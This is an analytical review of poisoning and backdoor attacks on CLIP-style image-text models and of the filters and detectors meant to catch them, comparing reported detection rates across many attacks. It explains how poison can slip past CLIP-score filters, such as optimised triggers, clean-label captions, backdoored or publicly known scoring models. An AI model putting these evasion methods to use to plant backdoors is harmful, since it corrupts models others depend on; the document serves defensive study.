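Comparing two downloads made at different times can still reveal which pages have changed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which is about text, suggests comparing snapshots of a page from successive crawls and treating pages with new user comments as riskier. For pictures, a developer could similarly check links more closely if their domain has changed hands. Carlini and colleagues also mention trusting a pair only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also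 discard every legitimate picture that appears on only one.

### A scoring model that has learned the backdoor

Scoring again assumes that the scoring model is sound. But it is a CLIP model, and it can learn a backdoor like any other CLIP model. Suppose its own training data included a few hundred patched photos with banana captions. It now places any picture with the patch close to captions about bananas. In this invented example, a clean model and a backdoored one score the patched deer photo with two different captions:

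| Caption | Clean scoring model | Backdoored scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a banana" | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| "a deer in long grass" | 0.31 | 0.16 |

At a threshold of 0.28, the clean model discards the false caption and keeps the true one, while the backdoored model does the reverse. A filter using the backdoored model would let the poison through and remove any honest pairs with that patch, which might have weakened the poison. The two models would score all other pictures nearly the same, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the difference.

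A high attack success rate alone doesn't prove that the poison would pass a CLIP-score filter. Zero-shot classification only requires the patched deer image to be more similar to the banana sentence than to the sentences for the other classes, which could happen at a score of 0.20. Filtering is stricter because the score has to exceed a fixed threshold or rank high in the whole pool.

The best evidence that the scores rise that far comes from *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), which tracked the similarity of poisoned pairs during training. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, one pass through the data was enough to make poisoned pairs inseparable from clean ones by similarity. A stricter threshold would then remove clean pairs at the same rate as poisoned ones.

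Their defence, SafeCLIP, has to deal with this problem because it scores the training data with the same model it is training. For the first five passes, the model compares pictures only with pictures and captions only with captions, so it can't learn a false link between a picture and its caption. A picture of a deer with a banana caption ends up near other pictures of deer. SafeCLIP then trains the model for one pass with the ordinary CLIP loss, at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate. After that, it scores every pair and puts the highest-scoring ones in a "safe" set.

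Yang and colleagues varied the number of these slow CLIP passes. The attack was targeted poisoning at a rate of 0.05%, using copies of chosen photos with false captions.

| Slow passes with the CLIP loss | Poisoned pairs that entered the safe set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.28% |
| 1 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 6.8% |

With no CLIP pass, the model hasn't yet learned to connect pictures with words, so its scores are nearly useless. In one of the datasets tested, the safe set normally held about 11% of all pairs, so 12.28% is roughly what random selection would give. One pass teaches the model the common, correct associations but not yet the rare false ones. After a second pass at the same low rate, about 75 times as much poison gets into the safe set. This model is scoring data it is still learning from, unlike a finished model filtering a new crawl, but the result shows that very little exposure to poison can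 make similarity scores unreliable.

A backdoored scoring model could let much more poison through a filter. In the earlier illustration with bell-shaped scores, a threshold of 0.281 kept 30% of the clean pairs and 0.6% of the mismatched poison. If an attacker plants 300 mismatched pairs, about two survive, but about 90 survive if a backdoored scoring model gives them the same scores as clean pairs. Carlini and Terzis got a strong backdoor from 75 pairs in training sets of up to about a million, so the extra pairs could turn a failed attack into a working one, at least on a small dataset.

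### How a scoring model could become compromised

For this to work, the scoring model must already respond to the attacker's trigger when filtering starts. An attacker could publish a backdoored CLIP model and hope that dataset builders adopt it, or poison web data that will be used to train a future scoring model. Either plan takes patience, because the attacker must plant the same trigger and target again in the data to be filtered.

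Fang and colleagues note that most large public image-text datasets, including LAION-5B and DataComp-1B, depend on OpenAI's CLIP models. This offers some protection, because those models are several years old and can't have learned a trigger that somebody invents today. But any false association already in them would affect all of these datasets, and outsiders can't inspect the 400 million pairs the models were trained on.

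*Who's in and who's out?* suggests that OpenAI's CLIP, when used as a filter, may favour data resembling its own training set, and advises against using it to build future datasets. The study examined which social groups the filter excludes and didn't test for poison. If CLIP does favour such data, a false association could pass from one dataset to the next. The scoring model would keep pairs that repeat the association, a new model would learn it from those pairs, and a developer might then use the new model as a filter.

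Newer filters can still inherit backdoors. Fang's team started their best filter from OpenAI's weights and trained it further on checked captions, which may or may not have removed any backdoor in those weights. They trained their public alternative on CC12M, CC3M and a set of stock photos. Huang and colleagues found the accidental birthday-cake backdoor in models trained on CC3M and on CC12M, so the public filter could have it too, and accuracy tests wouldn't reveal it.

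An attacker may not need a backdoor if the scoring model is public. In the Shadowcast attack, Xu's team changed a photo's pixels slightly until its embedding resembled that of another concept. Someone with the weights of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 could presumably alter a deer photo in the same way until it scored well with a banana caption. A scoring model with different weights might still give that pair a low score, so keeping the model private, or using one the attacker doesn't expect, should make the attack harder.

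### Noisy training data and the missing test

One experiment directly tested the effect of bad training data on a filter, although it involved no attacker. Fang and colleagues took 10 million pairs from CC12M, which is fairly clean, and gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs from the web. They trained a CLIP model on each mixture, used it to filter the same pool of 128 million pairs, and trained a new model on the pairs it kept.

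As the share of unfiltered pairs grew, the filters' accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily, but their usefulness as filters dropped much faster. With even a small share of unfiltered pairs in its training set, a filter produced a dataset only slightly better than the raw pool. The paper calls such a training set "poisoned", but the term here refers to ordinary web noise, such as file names used as captions.

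The experiment is good evidence that a scoring model's training data deserves more care than the model's ImageNet accuracy would suggest. It is weak evidence about backdoors, which do a different kind of damage. Noise makes a filter worse on all sorts of pairs, and a developer notices when models trained on the filtered data are less accurate. A backdoored filter would still choose good data almost everywhere and fail only on pictures with the trigger.

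No published study appears to have filtered a dataset with a deliberately backdoored CLIP model and counted the poison it kept. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) comes close. It tests one clean and several backdoored CLIP models, all frozen ViT-B/32, in other uses, including searching and reranking real pictures and captions. Reranking also relies on similarity scores, but it only needs the order of a few candidates, whereas a filter compares each pair's score with a threshold. A researcher could run the missing experiment with fairly little compute by scoring one poisoned dataset with a clean and a backdoored model and comparing the recall.

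Until someone does this, the obvious precaution is to require a good score from two models trained on different data, since an attacker would then have to compromise both. Developers have little incentive to do so. Fang's team found that combining several filtering models took more computation without improving the result, though they measured accuracy, not resistance to attack. Research on detection usually assumes the scoring model is sound. Yang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, which drops pairs with low similarity, needs a clean pretrained CLIP model, and Chen and colleagues give their defender pretrained encoders that the attacker hasn't touched.

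## Measured detection rates of CLIP-score filters

Dataset builders adopted the CLIP score to remove bad alt text. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) proposed using it against poisoned pairs as well. They studied image search, where a user types a description and gets back the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the description's embedding. One of their attacks pairs captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes, so that a later search for sheep returns aeroplanes.

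In one experiment, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was trained further on a small collection of captioned photos that included 125 added poisoned pairs (0.08%). When captions about sheep were then used as image searches, aeroplanes appeared among the first five results for 86% of them, compared with 9% of randomly chosen captions. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

Yang, He and colleagues proposed a filter that computes the cosine distance between picture and caption, which is 1 minus the CLIP score, and removes pairs whose distance is too large. This is in effect LAION's rule, used as a defence against poisoning. They report that their defences significantly weakened the attacks and kept the model useful. But all three attacks in their paper attach captions from one class to pictures from another, so the result covers only poisoned pairs whose captions don't match their pictures.

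### False captions and altered pictures

Text-to-image generators also learn from image-text pairs. *Nightshade* (2023) describes poison that makes a generator draw, for example, a cat when the user asks for a dog. The paper tests a CLIP-score filter on two versions of the attack. The crude version pairs a photo of a cat with a caption about a dog. The Nightshade version pairs a photo of a dog with a caption about a dog, but slight pixel changes make the generator process the photo as if it showed a cat.

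Nightshade's developers made 300 poisoned pairs for each concept and set the CLIP-score filter to discard 10% of clean LAION pairs. The filter removed 89% of the crude pairs and 47% of the Nightshade pairs. Removing the detected pairs lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 4%.

Discarding 10% of the pairs at random would have removed only about 10% of the poison, so 47% is well above chance. The altered pixels probably affect the scoring model too, though much less than they affect the generator. The paper's explanation is that a generator's image encoder learns to reconstruct pictures and so depends on fine detail, whereas CLIP learns to match pictures with text and depends more on their general content. A scoring model adapted to detect such alterations might do better, but the paper leaves that to future work.

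The 89% detection rate for crude poison is lower than one might expect, since LAION's clean pairs had already passed a CLIP-score threshold. This may be because some of the swapped concepts are similar. For example, a caption about a dog fits a photo of a cat better than a photo of a car.

*Nightshade* also reports a precision of 91% for the crude pairs, meaning that 91% of the pairs the filter removed were poisoned. Given the filter's recall of 89% and false positive rate of 10%, about half of the tested pairs must have been poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the same filter would have a precision of about 4%.

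Nightshade's developers released it as an app for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission, and reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days. Altered pictures with matching captions are therefore probably already on the web.

### Nine attacks on CC3M

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a larger test. They poisoned 0.5% of CC3M, or about 16,500 pairs, with each of nine attacks and measured how well the CLIP score separated poisoned pairs from clean ones. The target was usually "banana", and the poisoned captions were template sentences with the target's name filled in. The last column below gives the share of clean pairs the filter must discard to catch every poisoned one.

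| Attack | What the attacker does to the picture | AUROC | Clean pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Overlays a faint second picture | 0.9948 | 29.11% |
| Trojan | Adds a specially computed patch | 0.9967 | 32.69% |
| BadNets | Adds a simple patch | 0.9964 | 34.11% |
| Label-consistent | Adds a trigger to pictures of the target | 0.7864 | 40.26% |
| WaNet | Warps the picture slightly | 0.9936 | 49.01% |
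| SIG | Adds a faint wave pattern | 0.9965 | 51.60% |
| mmPoison | Nothing; relies on a false caption | 0.9915 | 55.14% |
| ISSBA | Adds a nearly invisible trigger that varies by picture | 0.9953 | 55.86% |
| BadCLIP | Adds a patch optimised in CLIP's embedding space | 0.9010 | 64.77% |
| Average | | 0.9614 | 45.84% |

The CLIP score distinguishes poisoned pairs from clean ones almost perfectly for mmPoison, the attack by Yang, He and colleagues, and for six of the other attacks, with an average AUROC of 0.995. But even for these seven, a filter that catches every poisoned pair also discards between 29% and 56% of the clean data.

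Both results can hold because one is an average over all poisoned pairs and the other depends on a single pair. The average share of clean pairs that score lower than a poisoned pair equals 1 − AUROC. For ISSBA that is 0.47%, or fewer than one clean pair in 200. The highest-scoring poisoned pair, however, outscores more than half of the clean pairs.

Such exceptions are likely in a set of 16,500. If the attacker picks pictures without regard to content, a few will show bananas or other yellow fruit, and the banana caption will fit them.

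The AUROC also limits how many exceptions there can be. If a filter discards a share f of the clean pairs, it misses the poisoned pairs whose X is above f. Since the average of X is 1 − AUROC, Markov's inequality gives

$$\text{recall}(f)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{f}$$

Discarding 10% of the clean pairs therefore removes at least 96% of the BadNets poison and at least 91% of the mmPoison pairs, the hardest of the seven to rank. A developer who can tolerate a few remaining poisoned pairs can thus discard far fewer clean pairs than the table's last column suggests. But by the formula, up to 8.5% of the mmPoison pairs could still survive. That is about 1,400 pairs, several times the number that Carlini and Terzis used for a patch backdoor.

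Chen and colleagues also measured recall for five of the attacks at poisoning rates from 0.3% to 0.6%. Recall ranged from 86.63% to 93.88%, and for each attack it varied by less than three percentage points across the rates. Such small variation is expected from a filter that scores every pair separately. Chen and colleagues give no false positive rate for these figures, so they can't be compared with the recall in other tests.

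### Label-consistent poison in the same test

The label-consistent attack has by far the lowest AUROC in the table, 0.7864. On average, 21% of clean pairs score below a poisoned pair from this attack, compared with less than 1% for the simple patch. This fits the expectation that truthful captions make poisoned pairs harder to detect.

Still, 0.7864 is well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and the false positive rate at full recall is surprisingly low. Every poisoned pair from this attack scores lower than about 60% of the clean pairs. If the poisoned captions were ordinary descriptions of bananas, some of the pairs should score near the top.

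The ready-made sentences probably explain this result. "A photo of a banana" is true of a picture of bananas, but "ripe bananas in a blue bowl" describes the same picture better and should usually score higher. In the clean-label attack by Huang's team, the pictures kept their original captions, so the CLIP score would probably detect that version less reliably than the 0.7864 suggests.

SIG's AUROC of 0.9965 is also weak evidence that the CLIP score can detect poisoned pairs whose captions match their images. Its inventors designed SIG as an attack on image classifiers that leaves the labels unchanged, but Chen's team apparently put the wave pattern on unrelated pictures and replaced the captions, as they did in most of the other attacks. If the pictures had shown bananas, the captions would have matched them, and the score could hardly have separated them from clean pairs so well.

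The paper also describes a new attack designed to evade its detector. The attack optimises a trigger until images containing it have embeddings close to those of captions about the target. This should directly raise the CLIP scores of mismatched pairs, but the paper reports the result only for its new detector, not for the plain CLIP score.

### Nineteen attacks at a lenient threshold

Li and colleagues published a wider comparison in September 2026. They reproduced 19 attack configurations from the original papers or code, using the original poisoning rates. Eight involve models that match images with text, such as CLIP, and nine involve fine-tuning a vision-language model that writes answers or captions. The other two were originally attacks on image-only models, so Li's team added each image's class name as its text.

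Their CLIP-score filter removed 36.54% of the poisoned pairs on average and 4.55% of the clean ones. These are the results for twelve of the attacks:

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Chosen pictures with false captions | 100% | 4.82% |
| BadCLIP | Optimised patch linked to the target's text | 97.73% | 3.60% |
| Patch backdoor | Patched pictures with false captions | 97.40% | 4.55% |
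| VL-Trojan | Trigger with a response chosen by the attacker | 96.55% | 4.58% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | Fluent false captions | 93.67% | 4.12% |
| BadCLIP++ | A stealthier successor to BadCLIP | 26.33% | 4.94% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Common word as trigger, slightly altered picture | 9.11% | 4.82% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | Target phrase tied to something in the picture | 7.85% | 4.90% |
| CBV | Clean-label attack on a vision-language model | 7.60% | 4.91% |
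| C2 Attack | Natural concept as trigger, wrong label | 1.08% | 5.07% |
| Shadowcast | Altered picture with a true caption | 0% | 5.18% |
| MP-Nav | Plausible pairs selected for their effect on training | 0% | 5.09% |

The filter removed more than 93% of the poison in six of the nineteen configurations compared and less than 27% in the other thirteen, so none has a recall near the overall average. Recall averages 97.5% in the first group and 8.4% in the second. The median over all nineteen is 9.11%.

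The 36.54% figure therefore depends mainly on which attacks Li and colleagues included. The mean is 65.6% for the eight attacks on models that match pictures with text and 16.1% for the nine on fine-tuned vision-language models. It would have been close to 100% if they had tested only patch attacks with false captions, and close to zero if they had tested only attacks like Shadowcast.

The filter's recall on most of the consistent or nearly consistent attacks is close to its false positive rate, so it removes their poisoned pairs about as often as clean pairs. For example, it removed 7.60% of the poisoned pairs from CBV, a clean-label attack, only slightly more than the 4.91% of clean pairs it removed.

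The recall figures of 0% are imprecise because they seem to come from a small sample. Every recall figure in the paper for MP-Nav is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the dataset contained only about 20 of its poisoned pairs. With 20 pairs, a filter with a true recall of 14% would still miss all of them about one time in twenty.

### How the size of the cut limits recall

The rates in this comparison are consistent with a filter that discards about the lowest-scoring 5% of each dataset. Discarding a fixed share limits recall when more than that share is poisoned. If half of a dataset is poisoned and the filter removes 5% of the pairs, it can remove at most 10% of the poison, even if every poisoned pair scores below every clean one.

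This happened with TokenSwap, a captioning attack that isn't in the table. Half of its dataset was poisoned, and the filter's recall was 6.27%. About 62% of the pairs the filter removed were poisoned, so the score was modestly informative despite the low recall. The rates for another attack, TrojVLM, imply a similar share of poison among the removed pairs. A half-poisoned dataset also contains a much larger share of poison than a web-scale one, where an attacker might control one pair in 10,000.

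The text in several of the fine-tuning datasets also differs from web captions. It can be an instruction or the answer to a question, and an unpoisoned answer such as "yes" or "two" barely describes the image. One dataset includes chest X-rays, which a CLIP model trained on ordinary web images may represent badly. Low recall on these datasets is therefore weaker evidence about filtering a web crawl than the results on CC3M. Li and colleagues tested five of the attacks on a sample of 100,000 CC3M pairs, and filtering by CLIP score removed more than 93% of the poison for every attack except BadCLIP++.

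Both papers are preprints, and each proposes its own detector to replace the CLIP score. Chen's compares suspicious captions with one another, and Li's looks for patterns shared across the dataset. Neither team therefore had much reason to look for the CLIP score's best settings, and Li's 5% cut is far more lenient than the filters used for LAION or DataComp. The resulting bias shouldn't be large for crude poison, where both papers found that the score works well. The evidence is weaker for consistent poison, because many of the figures come from a single run by a team with a rival method.

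### Would a better judge of agreement help?

Li and colleagues also tested VDC, a filter that uses a multimodal language model to check whether an image and its text agree. It should be able to detect errors that a single similarity score misses. Its average recall was higher, at 46.90%, but it also discarded 23.04% of the clean pairs.

VDC did no better than chance on the poisoned pairs whose images and captions agree most closely. It removed 14% of the Shadowcast pairs and none of the MP-Nav pairs, while discarding more than 23% of the clean pairs in each dataset. This suggests that a crude measure of agreement isn't the main reason the CLIP score fails on these attacks, since even a more capable filter has no mismatch to find when an image and its caption agree. VDC also did poorly on targeted poisoning, which the CLIP score caught completely, so some of VDC's misses may come from how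 it works rather than from the attacks.

BadCLIP++ shows the opposite pattern. VDC removed 89.67% of its poisoned pairs and 31.03% of the clean pairs, whereas the CLIP-score filter removed only 26.33% of the poisoned pairs. The text in these pairs apparently doesn't match the picture very well, at least when a different kind of model is used to check it. The attacker's trigger plausibly raises the similarity that CLIP computes without changing what the picture shows. If so, BadCLIP++ gets past the filter mainly by exploiting the scoring model rather than by using better captions.

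### Conflicting results for BadCLIP

The 97.73% recall for BadCLIP conflicts with the attack-strength test, in which Li and colleagues compared weaker and stronger versions of five attacks. On the strongest versions, at a 5% false positive rate, the CLIP score's recall was at most 13%, and for BadCLIP it was 2%.

| Attack | Recall in the main comparison | Recall in the attack-strength test |
|---|---|---|
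| BadCLIP | 97.73% | 2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.11% | 12% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 7.85% | 13% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 2% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 10% |

Detection rates for the other four attacks differ by ten percentage points or less between the two experiments, which small samples or slightly different data could explain. The threshold can't explain the gap for BadCLIP, because the main comparison had the lower false positive rate, 3.60%. A difference in the attack's strength can't explain it either, because BadCLIP succeeded about 70% of the time without a defence in both experiments.

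Other evidence favours the higher figure. In the main comparison, filtering by CLIP score eliminated nearly all of the attack's success, which would be hard to explain if the filter had missed most of the poison. Chen's team independently measured an AUROC of 0.9010 for BadCLIP. In the attack-strength test, the clean and poisoned scores had almost the same median, so the AUROC was probably close to 0.5.

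But the results of Chen and colleagues don't match the main comparison either. A recall of 97.73% at a false positive rate of 3.60% requires an AUROC of at least 0.94. The three measurements may come from different versions of the attack. BadCLIP optimises its patch against a CLIP model, and the patch would probably raise the score much more if the filter used that same model for scoring. Until someone tests this, BadCLIP is poor evidence either for or against the filter. Replacing 97.73% with 2% would lower the average over the nineteen attacks from 36.54% to 31.5%.

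### What a filter that keeps 30% might catch

None of these experiments measured recall at the strictness that dataset builders use. DataComp's rule keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. On the poisoned CC3M datasets of Chen and colleagues, it would remove about 70% of the clean pairs. That would be enough to catch every poisoned pair in all nine of their attacks, since the hardest to detect, BadCLIP, required removing 64.77% of the clean pairs for full recall.

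That conclusion may not carry over to a raw web crawl. CC3M was already filtered to remove many poor captions, so its clean pairs should score higher than those in a crawl, while a poisoned pair would score the same in either dataset. Suppose the highest-scoring mismatched pair scores 0.29. It could easily rank in the lower 65% of CC3M, but it would pass in the DataComp pool, where the ViT-B/32 threshold for the top 30% is 0.281. For the seven attacks that the score ranked almost perfectly, few poisoned pairs would probably pass this way, because most of them score far lower.

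A stricter cut would also remove more of the poison that Li and colleagues found hard to detect. In their attack-strength test, the median Shadowcast pair scored lower than about three quarters of the clean pairs. A threshold that discards the lowest-scoring quarter of the clean pairs should therefore remove about half of the Shadowcast poison, although a 5% cut removed almost none. For MP-Nav and the Text-Guided and Concept-Guided backdoors, the poisoned and clean medians are nearly equal. If the rest of the scores are as similar, a filter that discards 70% of the clean pairs would also remove about 70% of the poison, leaving the poisoning rate about the same.

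## Detectors that compare each pair with the rest of the dataset

Poisoning attacks depend on repetition, which leaves traces across the dataset even when every pair has a normal CLIP score. A model trained on the data may group all the pictures containing a trigger apart from the others, captions that promote the same target resemble each other, and a poisoned pair's caption may differ from the captions of similar pictures. Detectors that use these traces find much of the poison that CLIP-score filters miss, although tests of one detector have given nearly opposite results.

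### Pictures far from their neighbours

Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP model on the untrusted dataset, including its poisoned pairs. Suppose the dataset contains patched photos of deer, cars and houses, all with banana captions. The model learns to give these photos similar embeddings because they share a patch and a target. Their embeddings then form a small cluster away from those of ordinary photos of deer, cars and houses.

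In the full dataset, each patched photo would have the other patched photos as close neighbours. The method therefore compares each photo with only a random batch of 2,048 pairs, using both image and text embeddings. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a patched photo is usually the only one in its batch, and even its nearest neighbours are far away.

The simplest measure of this isolation is the k-distance, the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. Huang's team set k to 16. But clean pictures of unusual subjects can also lie far apart, so a large k-distance isn't always suspicious. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by dividing a point's k-distance by those of its neighbours:

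$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(q)$ contains the k nearest neighbours of point q, and $d_k$ is the k-distance. A value near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. A much larger value means that q is much more isolated than its neighbours.

In this small example, five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, and k is 2:

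| Point | Two nearest neighbours | 2-distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 and 2 | 7 | 5.25 |

The point at 9 has a 2-distance of 7. Its neighbours at 3 and 2 have 2-distances of 2 and 1, so its SLOF is the average of 7/2 and 7/1, which is 5.25. This is by far the highest value in the table.

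Adding two more points, at 9.1 and 9.2, hides the point at 9. Its 2-distance falls from 7 to 0.2, and its SLOF falls to 1.5, below the value for the ordinary points at 0 and 3. A detector can miss poisoned pairs in the same way if a batch contains enough of them.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) refines SLOF by taking into account how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the number of points within distance r of a point grows in proportion to $r^m$, the local intrinsic dimensionality there is m. DAO uses an estimate of this value at each neighbour, $m_o$, as an exponent:

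$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{m_o}$$

SLOF is the special case of DAO in which every exponent is 1. If the distances in the table came from a region with dimensionality 2, the isolated point would have a DAO score of 30.6 and the points at 0 and 3 would each score 4. The refinement made little difference in practice. For the patch attack on a ResNet-50, SLOF and DAO both had an AUROC of 0.9986.

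### Results for SLOF

Huang and colleagues tested these measures on their 2.3 million CC3M pairs, with poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. The table gives SLOF's AUROC and the share of clean pairs it must discard to catch 95% of the poison:

| Attack | AUROC, ResNet-50 | Clean pairs lost, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 | Clean pairs lost, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 0.9986 | 0.25% | 0.9642 | 22.91% |
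| Patch, clean-label | 0.9710 | 11.23% | 0.7148 | 79.08% |
| Faint second picture | 0.9988 | 0.03% | 0.8843 | 62.72% |
| Slight warp | 0.9985 | 0.30% | 0.9659 | 22.06% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 0.9874 | 4.36% | 0.8616 | 56.07% |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.9996 | 0.06% | 0.9851 | 5.72% |

On the ResNet-50, density detection also works fairly well against clean-label poison, whose captions are true. SafeCLIP, which relies on the similarity between picture and caption, had an AUROC of 0.4693 on the same poison, slightly worse than guessing. The density measure can do better because it detects the repeated patch's effect on the model. SLOF's AUROC for clean-label poison was lower on two other datasets, CC12M and RedCaps, at about 0.89.

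On ViT-B/16 it mostly fails against clean-label poison, possibly because a patched photo of bananas with a true caption can stay close to clean photos of bananas. The warp attack used false captions, which probably helped to separate its pictures from similar clean ones, and the detector's AUROC against it was 0.9659. The clean-label attack was also weak on this encoder, with a success rate of 19.0%, so the model may not have learned the patch well enough to separate the poisoned pictures. That probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the warp attack succeeded even less often, 12.2% of the time.

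More elaborate measures weren't always better either. On ViT-B/16, plain k-distance detected the faint overlay with an AUROC of 0.9968, compared with 0.8843 for SLOF and 0.8450 for DAO. Huang's team suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data, whatever encoder the developer then trains on it.

To test how rare the poison has to be, they raised the poisoning rate of the patch attack:

| Poisoning rate | Average poisoned pairs in a batch | AUROC of SLOF, k = 16 |
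|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.9986 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.0000 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.0000 |
| 5% | 102 | 0.9987 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.6300 |

The detector kept working at poisoning rates up to 5%, even though a batch already has more than 16 poisoned pairs at 1%. This may be because the patched images were still less densely packed than clean ones. At 10%, increasing k to 256 restored the AUROC to 0.9999. An attacker is very unlikely to control 5% of a web-scale dataset, but might control that much of a small fine-tuning set.

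Detection on CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, but it first requires training an initial CLIP model, which takes roughly 100 GPU hours. A developer would therefore have to train twice. For CC12M, the initial training takes 400 GPU hours and detection takes 64.

The DAO ranking also led Huang's team to the birthday-cake pictures in CC3M, and a control experiment supports their suspicion of a backdoor. When they searched for a trigger for "a photo of great white shark", the patterns they found succeeded only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. The control is not an exact match, though, because these searches started from random patterns and the cake search started from a cake picture.

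### Captions that resemble one another

Chen and colleagues use the captions instead. Their detector, CASCADE, first finds a few pairs that are almost certainly poisoned and then searches for others with similar captions. It needs pretrained encoders but doesn't train a model on the untrusted data.

The first stage checks whether a caption fits its picture. A captioning model turns the picture's embedding into a text embedding that represents what the picture shows. CASCADE compares the picture's similarity to this generated text, $\hat t$, with its similarity to the actual caption, t:

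$$\Delta=\left|\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\hat t)-\mathrm{sim}(x,t)\,\right|$$

Suppose the patched deer has similarity 0.30 to its generated text and 0.17 to its banana caption, a difference of 0.13. For a correctly captioned deer, the difference might be 0.01. The detector compares the caption's score with the generated text's score for the same picture, so a picture that scores low with almost any text isn't automatically suspicious.

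CASCADE models the differences across the dataset as a mixture of three bell curves. It accepts a pair as clean if the probability that the pair belongs to the curve with the lowest average is above 0.8. It treats the 100 pairs with the largest differences as poisoned and sends the remaining pairs to the second stage.

The second stage relies on how the attacks work. An attacker who uses sentences such as "a photo of a banana" produces captions with very similar embeddings. CASCADE takes the captions of the 100 presumed poisoned pairs as a reference set R and gives each remaining caption a nonconformity score:

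$$A(t)=1-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\mathrm{sim}(t,r)$$

A low score means that the caption resembles the poisoned ones. To decide how low is low enough, CASCADE uses conformal prediction, a method that judges a score by its rank among reference scores. It also scores each reference caption against the other 99 and computes a p-value:

$$p(t)=\frac{1+\#\{r\in R: A(r)\ge A(t)\}}{1+|R|}$$

The null hypothesis is that the pair is poisoned, so a small p-value is evidence that it is clean. If only two of the 100 reference captions have a nonconformity score at least as high as the candidate's, p is 3/101, or about 0.03, and CASCADE accepts the pair as clean at a cutoff of 0.05. A caption that ranks in the middle of the reference set has a p-value of about 0.5, so CASCADE removes the pair.

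If a poisoned candidate is statistically interchangeable with the reference pairs, it has at most a 5% chance of passing this test. That condition holds only approximately, because the reference pairs are the 100 most mismatched in the dataset rather than a random sample of the poisoned pairs, and 2% to 8% of them were clean in the team's tests. A 5% pass rate could also let many poisoned pairs through, since Chen's team planted about 16,500 and 5% of those would be 825. The guarantee doesn't limit how many clean pairs the detector removes, and genuine captions about bananas are presumably among the most likely to be removed.

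These are the results on CC3M at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with DAO for comparison. "Clean pairs lost" is the share that a detector discards to catch every poisoned pair:

| Attack | AUROC, CASCADE | Clean pairs lost, CASCADE | AUROC, DAO | Clean pairs lost, DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (simple patch) | 0.9999 | 3.54% | 0.9527 | 2.06% |
| Blended | 0.9999 | 3.20% | 0.8450 | 3.33% |
| Trojan | 0.9999 | 4.05% | 0.9676 | 5.49% |
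| ISSBA | 0.9999 | 3.71% | 0.9422 | 8.14% |
| WaNet | 0.9999 | 3.63% | 0.9559 | 7.32% |
| SIG | 0.9999 | 3.22% | 0.9606 | 5.59% |
| mmPoison | 0.9999 | 3.77% | 0.9710 | 11.13% |
| Label-consistent | 0.9453 | 11.51% | 0.8274 | 18.94% |
| BadCLIP | 0.9358 | 15.44% | 0.9424 | 8.68% |
| Average | 0.9867 | 5.79% | 0.9294 | 7.85% |

CASCADE removed all the poison while discarding an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs, or about 190,000 pairs. Filtering by CLIP score alone had to discard 45.84% to do the same. CASCADE kept its advantage when Chen's team varied the set-up. Its average AUROC was 0.998 with "volcano" as the target and 0.990 when the dataset contained poison for three targets at once. Even when they made 80% of a 50-caption reference set clean, the AUROC stayed above 0.87 for every attack.

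These figures are less informative about consistent poison. The attacks used template captions, which are unusually easy to group. Even with templates, the label-consistent attack has one of the two lowest AUROCs. Original captions that happen to mention bananas would be more varied and would also fit their pictures, so the first stage could accept those pairs as clean before the second stage compared their captions with others.

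### Neighbours and repeated phrases

Li and colleagues propose TraceGuard, a detector that combines several traces. It takes embeddings from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 without training it further. For each pair, it finds the 10 pairs with the most similar images and, separately, the 10 with the most similar text, then computes six features.

Two of them measure neighbour support. If $N_x(i)$ contains the 10 nearest pictures to picture i, support from pictures to text is

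$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in N_x(i)}\mathrm{sim}(t_i,t_j)$$

The deer photo with a banana caption has low support because similar photos have captions about deer. The calculation can also run in the other direction, by finding captions similar to the banana caption and comparing their pictures with the deer photo.

Neighbour disagreement measures whether the order of the comparison matters. Starting from a pair, one can move to pairs with similar pictures and from there to pairs with similar text, or do the same in reverse order. If $P_x$ and $P_y$ are matrices that contain the weights for moving to picture neighbours and text neighbours, the feature is the length of row i of their commutator:

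$$D(i)=\left\lVert (P_xP_y-P_yP_x)_{i,:}\right\rVert_2$$

Both routes tend to lead to the same part of the dataset for ordinary pairs, but they lead to different parts when a pair's picture and text belong to different groups. A related feature, the support gap, measures how much less similar the neighbours are in the other medium than in the one TraceGuard used to find them.

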